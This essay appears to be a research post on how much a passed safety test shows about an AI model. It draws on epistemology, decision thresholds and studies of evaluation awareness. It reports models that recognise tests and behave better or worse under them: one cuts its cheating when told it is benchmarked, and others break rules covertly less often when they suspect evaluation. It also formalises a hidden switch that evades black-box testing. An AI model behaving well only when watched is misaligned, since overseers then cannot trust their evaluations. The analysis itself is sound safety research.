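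In *The transmission of support*, Chandler (2010) offers a replacement for this model. One of his objections, as Moretti reports it, is that the second condition is false even in the zebra case. Seeing stripes makes it somewhat more probable that the animals are zebras, even for a visitor who can't yet rule out painted mules. Moretti thinks the condition fails in most of Wright's other examples too. He also objects that Okasha proves the wrong thing. The support that fails to transmit is support for someone who already takes Q as given, and no evidence could make Q more probable for that person.

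The table of hypothetical models in the first section, where P starts at 0.90 and Q at 0.99, has the same problem. A pass raises P to 0.978, so Okasha's second condition is false and his model doesn't apply. Yet the result he wanted to explain still occurs, because the pass lowers Q to about 0.989.

Chandler's own model adds a threshold, *t*, above which a claim is probable enough to believe. Evidence justifies a claim if it raises the claim's probability and brings it above *t*. An argument then transmits justification if the following holds, and fails to transmit it if the three conditions are met but Q becomes no more probable:

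*If Pr(P | E) > Pr(P), Pr(P | E) > t, and P entails Q, then Pr(Q | E) > Pr(Q).*

With a threshold of 0.95, this correctly counts the benchmark argument as a failure, since the pass raises the probability of P above the threshold while the probability of Q falls. Wright's explanation is that E supports P only because Q already had support. Chandler translates this as the same three conditions plus Pr(Q) > *t*, but some successes meet those conditions as well as all the failures. In the lottery, the probability of Q was already far above any reasonable threshold, and the passport still raised it.

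Moretti repairs this by considering only first-time justification. His principle is:

*If Pr(P) ≤ t, Pr(P | E) > t, and P entails Q, then Pr(Q) ≤ t.*

Transmission fails when the evidence raises the probability of P above the threshold but the probability of Q was already above it. In the benchmark example, where the threshold is 0.95, the pass raises the probability of P from 0.90 to 0.978, but the probability of Q was already 0.99. So the pass gives the developer justification they lacked for believing that the model will behave acceptably in deployment, but they already had justification for believing that its acceptable behaviour isn't limited to tests.

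This test is clean, but it doesn't distinguish evidence that relies on Q from evidence that arrived after Q was justified. The lottery example fails it too, although the passport doesn't rely on the ticket sales. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, if the same condition ruled out strengthening justification, no argument could strengthen a conclusion that somebody already had reason to believe. Moretti accepts this and sketches a further model, in which the background information entails Q, so Q has a probability of 1 from the start and no evidence can raise it. He isn't fully satisfied with this model either, because Wright requires only that Q be justified beforehand, which is much less than being certain.

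In the benchmark example, we can show that the pass does rely on Q. A model that behaves acceptably only under test always passes, so a pass can never make Q more probable. P entails Q, so P can never be more probable than Q. If the probability of Q starts at 0.95 or below, then no pass on this test can raise the probability of P above 0.95, however many openly unsafe models the test catches. The developer must already have enough reason to believe Q before the pass can give enough reason to believe P. A conservative such as Wright would expect this, and here it follows from the arithmetic without any view about perception or entitlement. The passport has no such limit, because a winner born in 1970 would hardly ever have a passport that listed 1980 as the birth year.

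### Support that comes from somewhere else

If the 0.99 didn't come from the pass, it must have come from something else. On Martin Smith's account of transmission failure, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief based on some evidence is reliable if it is true in all the most normal situations in which that evidence is true. A belief can meet this condition even if the evidence contributes nothing to its reliability.

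In many normal situations, the zoo pen holds something other than zebras, but in none of them do the animals look like this. The visitor's belief that they are zebras is therefore reliable because of how they look, and Smith calls their looks a contributing basis for it. Her belief that they aren't disguised mules is also reliable, but because of its content, since it would be true in any normal situation, whatever she saw. The animals' looks are a non-contributing basis for that belief. Smith says that an inference from P to Q fails to transmit justification when the evidence is a contributing basis for believing P but not for believing Q.

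If it would be abnormal for a model to behave acceptably only under test, then a developer's belief in Q is reliable in Smith's sense with or without a test. This argument depends heavily on knowing what is normal. People know roughly how zoos work, but a new kind of AI model may have existed for only a few months, so a developer can't simply assume that behaving acceptably only under test would be abnormal.

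Duncan Pritchard points out that a zoo would gain little by painting mules to look like zebras, which gives a visitor evidence that the animals aren't disguised mules. He holds that a visitor who knows by looking that they are zebras can come to know by deduction that they aren't disguised mules, provided that her total evidence supports this well enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that she might gain knowledge this way but denies that it is a case of transmission, because the facts about zoos support the conclusion directly, whether or not she makes the deduction.

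Pritchard's version is more useful for AI because a developer can write such facts down for others to check. They might include what the training rewarded, or how models closely related to this one behaved with real users. A safety argument that openly bases Q on these facts is easier to criticise than one that appears to derive Q from a test score.

### From 0.999 to 0.9995

Suppose a developer has strong enough background evidence to put the probability of safety at 0.999 before testing, and a safe model is twice as likely to pass the test as an unsafe one. A pass then raises the odds of safety from 999:1 to 1,998:1, a probability of about 0.9995.

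After testing, the developer could truthfully report that it is 99.95% confident the system is safe, or that testing raised its confidence by about 0.05 percentage points. The first report gives the firmness of its confidence and makes the test sound impressive, while the second gives the increase and makes the test sound pointless.

But the pass has also almost halved the chance that the model is unsafe, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,999. If the developer had started at 0.50, the same pass would have raised the probability of safety to about 0.67, a rise of nearly 17 percentage points. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds, and the pass provides exactly one bit from either starting point. A small rise in probability when safety was already nearly certain is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a test. It may not be a good guide to the test's importance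 either, because halving a chance of 1 in 1,000 matters a great deal if the harm would be large enough.

### What a wrong release costs

Kaur also derives a rule for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer can make two mistakes, releasing an unsafe model or needlessly delaying a safe one. It should release when the expected cost of doing so is no greater than the expected cost of delay:

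*Pr(unsafe) × cost of a wrong release ≤ Pr(safe) × cost of a needless delay*

Let *L* be the cost of a wrong release divided by the cost of a needless delay. Rearranging the inequality shows that the odds of danger must be no more than 1 to *L*. By Bayes' rule, with the likelihood ratio written for danger rather than safety, the largest ratio that permits release is:

*τ = 1 / (L × odds of danger before the test)*

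If a wrong release would be 10,000 times as bad as a delay, the odds of danger must fall to 1 to 10,000 before release is justified. A developer who starts out 99.9% sure that a model is safe has odds of danger of 1 to 999, so τ is 999 divided by 10,000, or about 0.1. The test must therefore cut the odds about tenfold. If a safe model is twice as likely to pass as a dangerous one, a pass only halves them. Passing three independent tests of that quality would cut the odds eightfold, so the developer would need a fourth. Four tests that all miss the same dangers would cut them by less than the sixteenfold that independent tests would give.

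If a wrong release would be only 100 times as bad as a delay (*L* = 100), odds of danger of 1 to 999 are already far lower than they need to be. The developer could release the model untested, and a pass wouldn't change that decision. The test is still worth running if it could produce a result bad enough to stop the release, which would have to raise the odds of danger about tenfold. With this prior and this test, a pass turns a delay into a release only if *L* is between 999 and 1,998. At lower values the developer would release the model anyway, and at higher values it would delay even after a pass.

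By the same rule, the probability of safety must be at least *L* / (*L* + 1) to justify release. A threshold of 0.95 is therefore right if a wrong release is 19 times as bad as a delay (*L* = 19). If it is 10,000 times as bad, the probability must be about 0.9999. By that stricter standard, the pass in the table of hypothetical models doesn't justify believing even P, so the inference has no justification to transmit.

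Richard Rudner argued in a 1953 paper, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, that the strength of evidence needed to accept a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. Philosophers of science call this the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought that we would want much more assurance that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

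Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had already argued that somebody who reports a probability of 0.999 has accepted the claim that this is the probability, so the question of whether the evidence is strong enough comes up again. Rudner seems right about that, but reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others would still be better than simply announcing that a model is safe to release.

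Under Kaur's proposed template for reporting test results, developers would publish the threshold they used, along with the cost ratio and prior odds that produced it. A regulator who thought a wrong release was ten times as bad as the developer assumed could then redo the calculation. Without those figures, everyone else has to rely on the company's choice of ratio. The company would lose revenue from a delay but bear only part of the harm from, say, an engineered epidemic, which is a reason to make its choice public.

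The rule is simpler than most real decisions. It uses a single figure for the harm of a wrong release, but an unsafe model might insult customers or help someone build a weapon, so a developer would need to do the calculation separately for each kind of harm. The rule also leaves out alternatives to release other than delay, such as Anthropic's restricted access to Mythos 5.1, which has its own drawbacks and probability of harm.

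### Where a prior of 0.999 could come from

All these calculations start from a probability that somebody has to justify. The obvious source is a base rate, the share of comparable systems that turned out to be safe, but counting alone can't justify a very high probability without a very long record. If every possible success rate is initially treated as equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that the next case will be a success, after *n* successes and no failures, as (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). A developer whose last 20 models all turned out safe would get 21/22, or about 0.95. Reaching 0.999 would take 998 safe models in a row, far more frontier models than any company has released. Confidence that high would have to come mostly from understanding why the earlier models were safe.

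Whether the safety record of earlier models applies to the next one depends on why they were safe. Suppose that no earlier model had ever helped anyone make a biological weapon because none of them knew enough to be useful. Their record would be very weak evidence about the first model that did know enough, however similar its training and design. If the earlier models were harmless because of how they responded to such requests, and the developer had trained the new one in the same way, their record would be stronger evidence.

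Using a base rate as the prior can also mean counting the test twice. Suppose a company releases only models that pass, and 999 in every 1,000 of its released models turned out safe. The probability that a new model is safe, given that it passed, is then about 0.999. It would be a mistake to double the odds for the pass and raise the figure to 0.9995, because the 0.999 already includes the effect of passing. The prior should be the share of all comparable models that were safe before testing, including those the company then held back or retrained. Outsiders rarely have the data to work this out.

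Engineers who assess safety-critical software have met similar problems. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) mentions earlier work on two situations in which an old record may not carry over. A new system may replace an older one in the same environment, or the same system may move to a new environment. AI developers face the first when they put a new model into an existing product and the second when they give an existing model new tools or new users, and they sometimes face both at once.

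The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference, which doesn't require the assessor to commit to a single prior. She states only what she can defend about the system's reliability, considers every prior that fits, and bases her claim on the one that gives the worst result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends this method to derive worst-case probabilities that software will operate without failure in future.

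The same approach would change the release calculation a good deal. Suppose a developer can defend only the claim that its prior probability of safety is between 0.99 and 0.9999, and that a wrong release would be 10,000 times as bad as a delay. At 0.9999 the developer needs almost no evidence from the test, but at 0.99 the test must cut the odds of danger about a hundredfold. A cautious developer has to plan for the hundredfold cut even if it thinks 0.999 is about right, because the difference between 0.99 and 0.9999 is very hard to establish from a few dozen earlier models.

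In 2026, Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2, its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. It then placed Sonnet 5.5 below the threshold by comparing it with Opus 5.5. This was a reasonable use of earlier work, and the company had expert red-teamers' findings as well as scores. But the conclusions about the newer models should not be counted as additional successes in a base rate, because they depend on the earlier one. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 for the same reason, and then its argument about Sonnet 5.5 loses its support too. The uncertainty that Anthropic acknowledged about Mythos 5.1 also applies to the later judgements.

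Similar test scores also raise the question about Q again. To conclude that two models with the same scores would be equally limited in the hands of a weapons-maker, the developer needs reason to think that neither performs weakly only when tested. Evidence from the older model's actual use would help here in a way that more matching scores would not.

### A long record of safe flights

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire in the air on a routine mission over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, published its findings in 2009 as *The Nimrod Review*. In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the fire started when leaked fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

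The Nimrod had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to the passages of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 to produce, cost more than £400,000 and missed the key dangers. Haddon-Cave blamed incompetence and cynicism as well as complacency, but he thought the whole process had been undermined by a widespread assumption among the people involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case therefore became largely paperwork.

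Thirty years of flying makes it very unlikely that the aircraft had a fault that would destroy it within a few months of ordinary use. But the design changed during that time. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a consultancy's summary of the Review, names design flaws dating from 1969, 1979 and 1989 as crucial to the accident. Flights before 1989 couldn't have revealed the flaw introduced that year, or how it would combine with the older ones. Earlier incidents should also have served as a warning, and anyone who counted only crashes would have missed them and thought the fleet's record was better than it was.

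The assumption also made the check itself worse. In the calculations above, the prior doesn't affect the likelihood ratio, but for the Nimrod it did. Because people were already confident that the aircraft was safe, they examined it less carefully, which made them likely to conclude that it was safe whether or not it was. A favourable verdict that is about equally likely either way has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so four years of work added almost nothing to the evidence from the flying record.

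Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the Review as concluding that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of XV230. Investigators who already know where a fire started may overestimate how easy it was to find the danger beforehand. Still, people inspecting an aircraft can find a hazard like an exposed hot pipe near a possible fuel leak, if they think there may be something to find.

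## What if an unsafe model would pass the test too?

Careless checking made the Nimrod's safety case nearly worthless as evidence, but a test of an AI model can be just as uninformative even when the people running it are careful. A model that recognises the test and behaves well for that reason will pass no matter how badly it behaves once deployed.

Of every 1,000 hypothetical models in the first section's table, 10 behave acceptably only in tests. The test fails 126 of the 1,000, of which 45 are safe models that fail because of a strict scoring rule and 81 are openly unsafe. All 10 of the test-only models pass, so their share rises from 1 in 100 of all the models to about 1 in 87 of those that pass. A pass therefore lowers the probability of Q (that the model's acceptable behaviour isn't limited to tests) from 0.99 to about 0.989, even though it raises the probability of P (acceptable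 behaviour in deployment) to about 0.978.

A fall of about a thousandth in the probability of Q hardly matters in itself, but the developer hoped the pass would be evidence for Q, and it is slight evidence against it. A stricter version of the same test wouldn't help either. If it failed every openly unsafe model and passed every safe one, 910 of the 1,000 would pass, and P and Q would both have a probability of about 0.989, so all the remaining doubt about P would be doubt about Q.

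### White's argument

Roger White gave the general form of this result in 2006, as an objection to dogmatism about perception. In his example, E is the experience of seeing a hand, P is the claim that there is a hand, and Q is the claim that the person is not a handless brain in a vat whose experience of a hand is a hallucination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Transmission of Justification and Warrant* set out his reasoning, which comes to this:

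1. E is almost certain if P is true. It is also almost certain if Q is false, because the hallucination is part of the story.
2. The person had no particular reason to expect E, so Pr(E) is well below 1.
3. Evidence raises the probability of any claim that made the evidence more likely than it otherwise was. So E raises the probability of P, and it also raises the probability that Q is false.
4. E therefore lowers the probability of Q.
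5. P entails Q, so P can't be more probable than Q. Hence Pr(P | E) ≤ Pr(Q | E) < Pr(Q).

So E can raise the probability of P above a threshold for belief only if the probability of Q was already above it. We saw this limit in the benchmark example for one set of numbers, and by White's argument, it holds for any numbers that fit the first two steps.

For a benchmark, the first step is open to question, because a model of the hidden kind might sometimes fail to recognise a test and behave as badly there as it does in use. Q is true of 990 models in the table, and 864 of those, or about 87%, pass. If hidden models pass more often than that, a pass lowers the probability of Q, and if they pass less often, a pass raises it. For example, if they passed only half the time, a pass would raise the probability of Q from 0.99 to about 0.994. It is therefore worth measuring how reliably a model can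 recognise tests.

Dogmatists have several replies to White. Luca Moretti argued in 2015 that White assumes an experience has the same evidential force as the belief that one is having it, which a dogmatist needn't accept. Brian Weatherson questioned whether someone with no evidence about a hypothesis should give it a definite probability. Nicholas Silins pointed out that even if nobody can have justification for P without also having some for Q, it doesn't follow that the justification for P comes from the justification for Q.

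None of this helps the developer much. She reads the test result as a line in a log, so Moretti's point about experience doesn't apply. She may well have no definite probability for Q, but if hidden models always pass, a pass lowers any probability she might have given it, short of certainty. Even if Silins is right about where the justification for P comes from, the developer still needs justification for Q from outside the test.

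### Asking an informant whether she is sincere

Marc Alspector-Kelly reaches a similar verdict without using probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he is interested in "warrant" in a third sense, as whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. He starts from the conditions that must hold before anyone can learn something from a procedure. For instance, people can learn an object's colour by looking at it only if there is light. That condition is harmless because looking gives no answer in the dark. He calls a condition opaque when the procedure would have given the same answer even if the condition had not held.

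Alspector-Kelly gives the example of someone who wants to know whether an informant is sincere, and asks her. Her answer can't settle the question, because she would say yes even if she were insincere. He calls a project like this self-defeating.

He thinks the zebra argument has the same fault, though it is harder to see because the argument has two stages. If the animals were disguised mules, the visitor would still have looked at them, concluded that they were zebras, and deduced that they were not mules. The same applies to benchmarking a model. If Q were false, the model would still have passed, and the developer would still have inferred P from the result and Q from P.

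This explains the failure more simply than White's argument does, but it covers fewer cases. A condition is opaque only if the procedure would *always* have given the same answer. A hidden model that passes 95% of the time doesn't meet that description, though by White's reasoning a pass still counts slightly against Q. The probabilities are the better guide for AI tests, because recognition is a matter of degree.

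### The red ace

In *Replies Part IV*, Wright accepts that evidence can make a premise more probable while making a conclusion that follows from it less probable, but he denies that transmission failure consists in this. Suppose he deals 21 cards face down, 16 black and 5 red. Three are aces, two black and one red. Somebody picks a card without looking. The chance that she has the red ace is 1 in 21, so she can be very confident that she doesn't. Then Wright tells her that her card is red, and the chance rises to 1 in 5.

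She is less confident than before, but she arguably still has enough reason to expect a card other than the ace. If she had known nothing about the cards until she learned that hers was one of five red ones, including one ace, that would have been her first reason to expect this. In the original story, the same information replaces a stronger reason with this weaker one. Wright concludes that warrant can transmit to a conclusion even as the conclusion becomes less probable.

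The probability of Q falls in the benchmark example for much the same reason. The 16 black cards were 16 ways of not holding the red ace, and learning that the card is red rules them all out. Q was true of all 81 openly unsafe models that fail the test. A pass rules them out, which lowers the probability of Q, even though learning that a model isn't openly unsafe is no reason to think worse of it.

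So the fall alone doesn't prove that the benchmark argument fails to transmit warrant. The argument still fails, because the pass doesn't supply even a weaker reason for the conclusion. The card player learns something that would have supported her conclusion even if she had started from ignorance. A developer who had no idea how common hidden models are would have no more reason to think her model safe after a pass than before it. The original developer's 0.989 comes entirely from the 0.99 she started with.

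Wright adds that background information can restore transmission, as it did at the zoo with the horse-loving owner. For a developer, the equivalent would be a good reason to think a hidden model would probably have failed this test, perhaps because the test inputs were so similar to real ones that the model could rarely tell them apart.

### How well models recognise tests

Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine frontier models which were which. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against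 0.92 for people. For transcripts of models working as agents, that is, carrying out tasks with tools, the highest score was 0.95.

In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer tests and a wider range of real use. They used 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, and chose the questions separately for each model because questions that worked well for one could do little better than chance for another. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best within each of the three commercial families. The ability also seems to grow predictably with model size, as Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues found in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025).

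These scores have three limitations. Li and colleagues found that which model had taken part in a real conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. For example, all the judges rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. Finally, the method depends on models answering honestly when asked whether a transcript is a test, and neither this study nor earlier ones checked that they do.

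Other researchers count how often models mention being tested without anyone asking. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in some of its tests. According to the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a finding by the lab Neo Research that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these models.

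A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the statements of six open models with their internal activity. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell test prompts from real ones using only the numbers inside the model. At the best layer, it scored above 0.7 for every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's written outputs contained no sign of awareness, and the prompts that the probe rated as most test-like were hardly more likely to produce a remark about testing (the correlation never exceeded 0.19). Counting remarks may therefore miss most cases where a model recognises a test. However, the probe may partly have learned to tell one style of writing from another, because the test prompts came from benchmarks of mathematics, truthfulness and honesty, and the real ones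 from ordinary chats.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 tries to get closer to measuring how a model's awareness of a test affects its behavior. The forum user cheema (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for the earlier Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

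As cheema complains, the card gives little or no information about whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore can't tell how much less to trust the audit, even though they know that awareness affected something in 43% of the transcripts.

### When recognition changes behaviour

If a model recognises every test but behaves as it would have anyway, its recognition does not count against Q. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes.

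Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in September 2025, in a study of training meant to stop models from covertly breaking rules. Across 26 kinds of test, the training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often reasoned about being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that covert actions became rarer with this awareness and more common without it. Some of the fall may therefore reflect better recognition of tests, and so overstate the improvement in real use. Li and colleagues mention several other studies, including one by Anthropic, in which strengthening or removing the internal signs of test awareness changed behaviour that matters for safety.

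peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a simpler version on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The task offered the model an obvious way to cheat, and in half of the comparison the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. That line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, which the post calls very tentative, and a model might read the added line as a hint not to cheat. But a drop that large is what one would expect if Q were false of Fable 5.2, at least for this kind of cheating.

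Models can also behave worse in a test than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, the company's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones, the text they generated included a statement that they were being evaluated.

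This seems to be because the models often misjudged what the test was for. They heeded the warnings in 46.1% of attempts overall, but in 61.3% when they correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, and in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their input. In that last case, they presumably mistook the warning for one of those instructions.

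This is only limited reassurance. The scores were too low because the models often guessed the purpose wrong, and they did better when they guessed right. If later models get better at guessing, the scores could become too high. However, the guesses were not randomly assigned, so guessing right may not be why the models did better. A clearer warning might have made a model more likely both to guess the purpose and to comply. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they matched the tests to real cases only approximately.

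When a model recognises that it is being tested, its behaviour sometimes improves a good deal, sometimes barely changes and sometimes gets worse. The effect can differ even between two versions of the same model, so a developer can't settle Q for a new model by citing a study of an old one.

### What could play the part of the passport

Independent evidence for Q has to distinguish the two possibilities, as the passport did with the twins. It must therefore be evidence that a model that behaves well only under test would be unlikely to produce.

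A hidden model might fail a test that it mistakes for real use. Suppose it fails to recognise 1 test session in 100, and misbehaves whenever that happens. Its chance of passing 100 sessions is then about 37%, if its mistakes are independent. Given the other numbers in the table, a pass would raise the probability of Q from 0.99 to about 0.996. A few sessions that the model doesn't recognise as tests can therefore raise the probability of Q more than any number of sessions that it does recognise.

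It is hard to make the sessions independent, because a single clue shared by all of them would let the model recognise every one as a test. Developers try to avoid such clues by building tests from real use. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now bases some scenarios on transcripts of real internal work and runs them on realistic infrastructure. OpenAI has tried simulations based on anonymised real conversations but, according to Infobae, warns that a model can still notice when the simulated tools respond inconsistently. OpenAI also says that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so evidence of this kind goes out of date.

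Researchers could also use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. They could suppress the internal signs that a model is treating its situation as a test, then run the test again. An unsafe model that behaves well only when tested would probably start to misbehave. If the model still behaved well, and the suppression had worked, there would be a real reason to believe that it is safe to deploy.

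That proviso is hard to check. When Heidari and colleagues strengthened the signal their probe had found, models mentioned being tested more often, so the signal does influence what models write. But strengthening it too much could damage the model, and one model began to return empty responses. The probe also performed worse than chance at some layers. If researchers suppress a signal and the model's behavior doesn't change, being tested may not affect that behavior, or they may have suppressed the wrong signal.

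Konrad and colleagues argue more broadly that internal inspection is not sufficient. They accept it as evidence, but call letting it decide whether to deploy a system the "open-box fallacy". In one of their examples, a clinical study, a model's internal activity revealed information about hazards 53 percentage points more often than the model acted on it in its outputs. An inspector who found this information and expected the model to respond to the hazard would often have been wrong. They also point out that societies license surgeons without understanding how their brains produce each decision, relying instead on examinations, monitoring and the power to withdraw the licence.

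This is convincing about deployment, which also depends on who will use the system and who answers for its mistakes, but less convincing about Q, which concerns the narrower question of whether a model treats tests differently. Looking inside the model is one of the few ways to investigate that question without relying on how the model behaves under observation. The comparison with surgeons is also weaker here than it looks. Long experience of surgeons allows an examination board to assume that one who operates well under supervision won't operate dangerously once it ends, but it is still in doubt whether a new model that behaves safely during a test will do so afterwards.

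Records of real use after release are the evidence that an unsafe model is least likely to produce. If a model has behaved acceptably for many real users, its good behaviour isn't confined to tests. But these records arrive too late to support the first decision to release, unless the developer begins with a small group of users. They also exist only if someone monitors the model. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of documents for medical AI devices approved in the United States, in which only 9.0% included a study planned to follow the device's performance after release.

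Real use may also have this problem to some extent. The OpenAI models sometimes stated that they were being evaluated when they were doing real work, so some of their good behaviour there may have come from thinking they were in a test. A model might also behave well because it knows that the company monitors its work. Business Standard reports that Anthropic acknowledges its models may understand its oversight better than its researchers believe. A long record of good behaviour under monitoring would then not show how the model behaves where monitoring is weak.

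None of these sources has to be sufficient alone. Realistic tests fail when they contain clues that a model can detect, interpretability fails when researchers misread the model, and records of use fail when a model can identify who is watching. Because the three mostly fail for different reasons, agreement between them would be much stronger evidence than agreement between three similar benchmarks. Anthropic says it intends to keep several parallel lines of argument for its safety claims.

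### Srivastava's limits on testing from outside

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, tries to prove how little a tester can learn from a model's outputs alone. His unsafe model contains a hidden switch. When the switch is off, its outputs are exactly those of a safe model. The switch comes on for at most a fraction ε of test inputs but at least a fraction δ of real ones. Let *m* be the number of tests and *L* the difference in average harm between outputs with the switch on and off, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the tester draws inputs at random from the test distribution, then for any method of estimating the harm in deployment,

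*average error ≥ (δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m*

for either the safe model or the unsafe one, whichever the method handles worse.

Suppose the switch comes on for 1 test input in 100,000 and for 20% of real inputs, and that *L* is 1. After 10,000 tests, every method of estimation is off by at least 4.5 percentage points on average, because there is about a 90% chance that the unsafe model's switch never comes on during the tests, and in that case the tests can't distinguish it from the safe model. In the benchmark example, a pass counted against Q whenever hidden models passed more than about 87% of the time, so with those numbers even 10,000 clean tests would be very slight evidence that the model had hidden behavior.

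The result is sound, but how much it matters depends on whether real models resemble the one in this example, which almost never mistakes a test for real use. The models that Li and colleagues measured were much less accurate at telling the two apart. Even the best of them would rate a random real conversation as more test-like than a random test about 11% of the time. A small ε is still possible, because a cautious model could misbehave only when it was nearly certain that its situation was real. It would then very rarely misbehave under test, though it would also have fewer chances to misbehave in use. Srivastava says that he constructs worst cases and that his bounds don't show that ordinary trained models have such a switch.

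He also considers testers who choose each input based on earlier responses, as red-teamers do. Here the bound is much weaker, because he scatters the switch at random over all possible inputs, so on average it comes on as rarely in real use as in testing. With the numbers above, the guaranteed error falls to about 2 in a million. To get a large gap between testing and use against such a tester, he needs a secret cryptographic key, which someone in the deployment environment uses to produce inputs that turn the switch on. The tester can't produce such inputs without the key. This setup represents deliberate sabotage well, but it has little to do with a model that picked up different habits for tests and real use during training.

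The most important assumption is that the tester has no access to real inputs. Srivastava argues that looking inside the model avoids the limits, and he calculates how many samples a tester with an internal probe would need. But his calculation also gives the tester samples from deployment, which the outside tester never had, and those samples would be enough without the probe. His formula requires about 39,500 samples, even with a perfect probe, to estimate the rate of harm to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. A tester who ran the model on randomly chosen real inputs and scored the outputs would need about 740, by the standard inequality he uses in his own proof.

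In his framework the switch depends only on the input, so a real input turns it on wherever someone runs the model. An actual model might detect that the input was a copy of an old conversation. The developer would then have to make the copy convincing, a difficulty OpenAI and Anthropic already face with their realistic tests.

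## How much does a clean result show about rare harms?

Even if a developer has good independent reason to accept Q and has taken its test inputs from real use, a clean result could still mislead it, because a small test often misses a rare harm. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited sets of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 such prompt in 10,000 has about a 95% chance of giving no harmful answers to those 520.

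This calculation treats the prompts as independent trials, each with the same chance of a harmful answer. Real benchmarks don't quite fit that description, but it is the simplest place to start.

### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo and her coauthor Spanos set two requirements for a passed test to count as evidence for a claim in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (2006). The result must agree with the claim, and if the claim were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with it less well. In their example, a very high score on a hard exam is good evidence that a student has mastered the material if hardly anyone who hadn't mastered it could score so high.

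A clean result on 520 prompts agrees with the claim that the harm rate is below 1%. If that claim is false, the rate is at least 1%, and the chance of seeing at least one harmful output is at least

*1 − 0.99^520 ≈ 0.995*

The claim that the rate is below 1% therefore passes with a severity of about 0.995. For the claim that the rate is below 0.1%, the severity is 1 − 0.999^520, or about 0.41. A model that produced harm 1 time in 1,000 would have passed this test about 59% of the time, so passing is poor evidence that the rate is lower than that.

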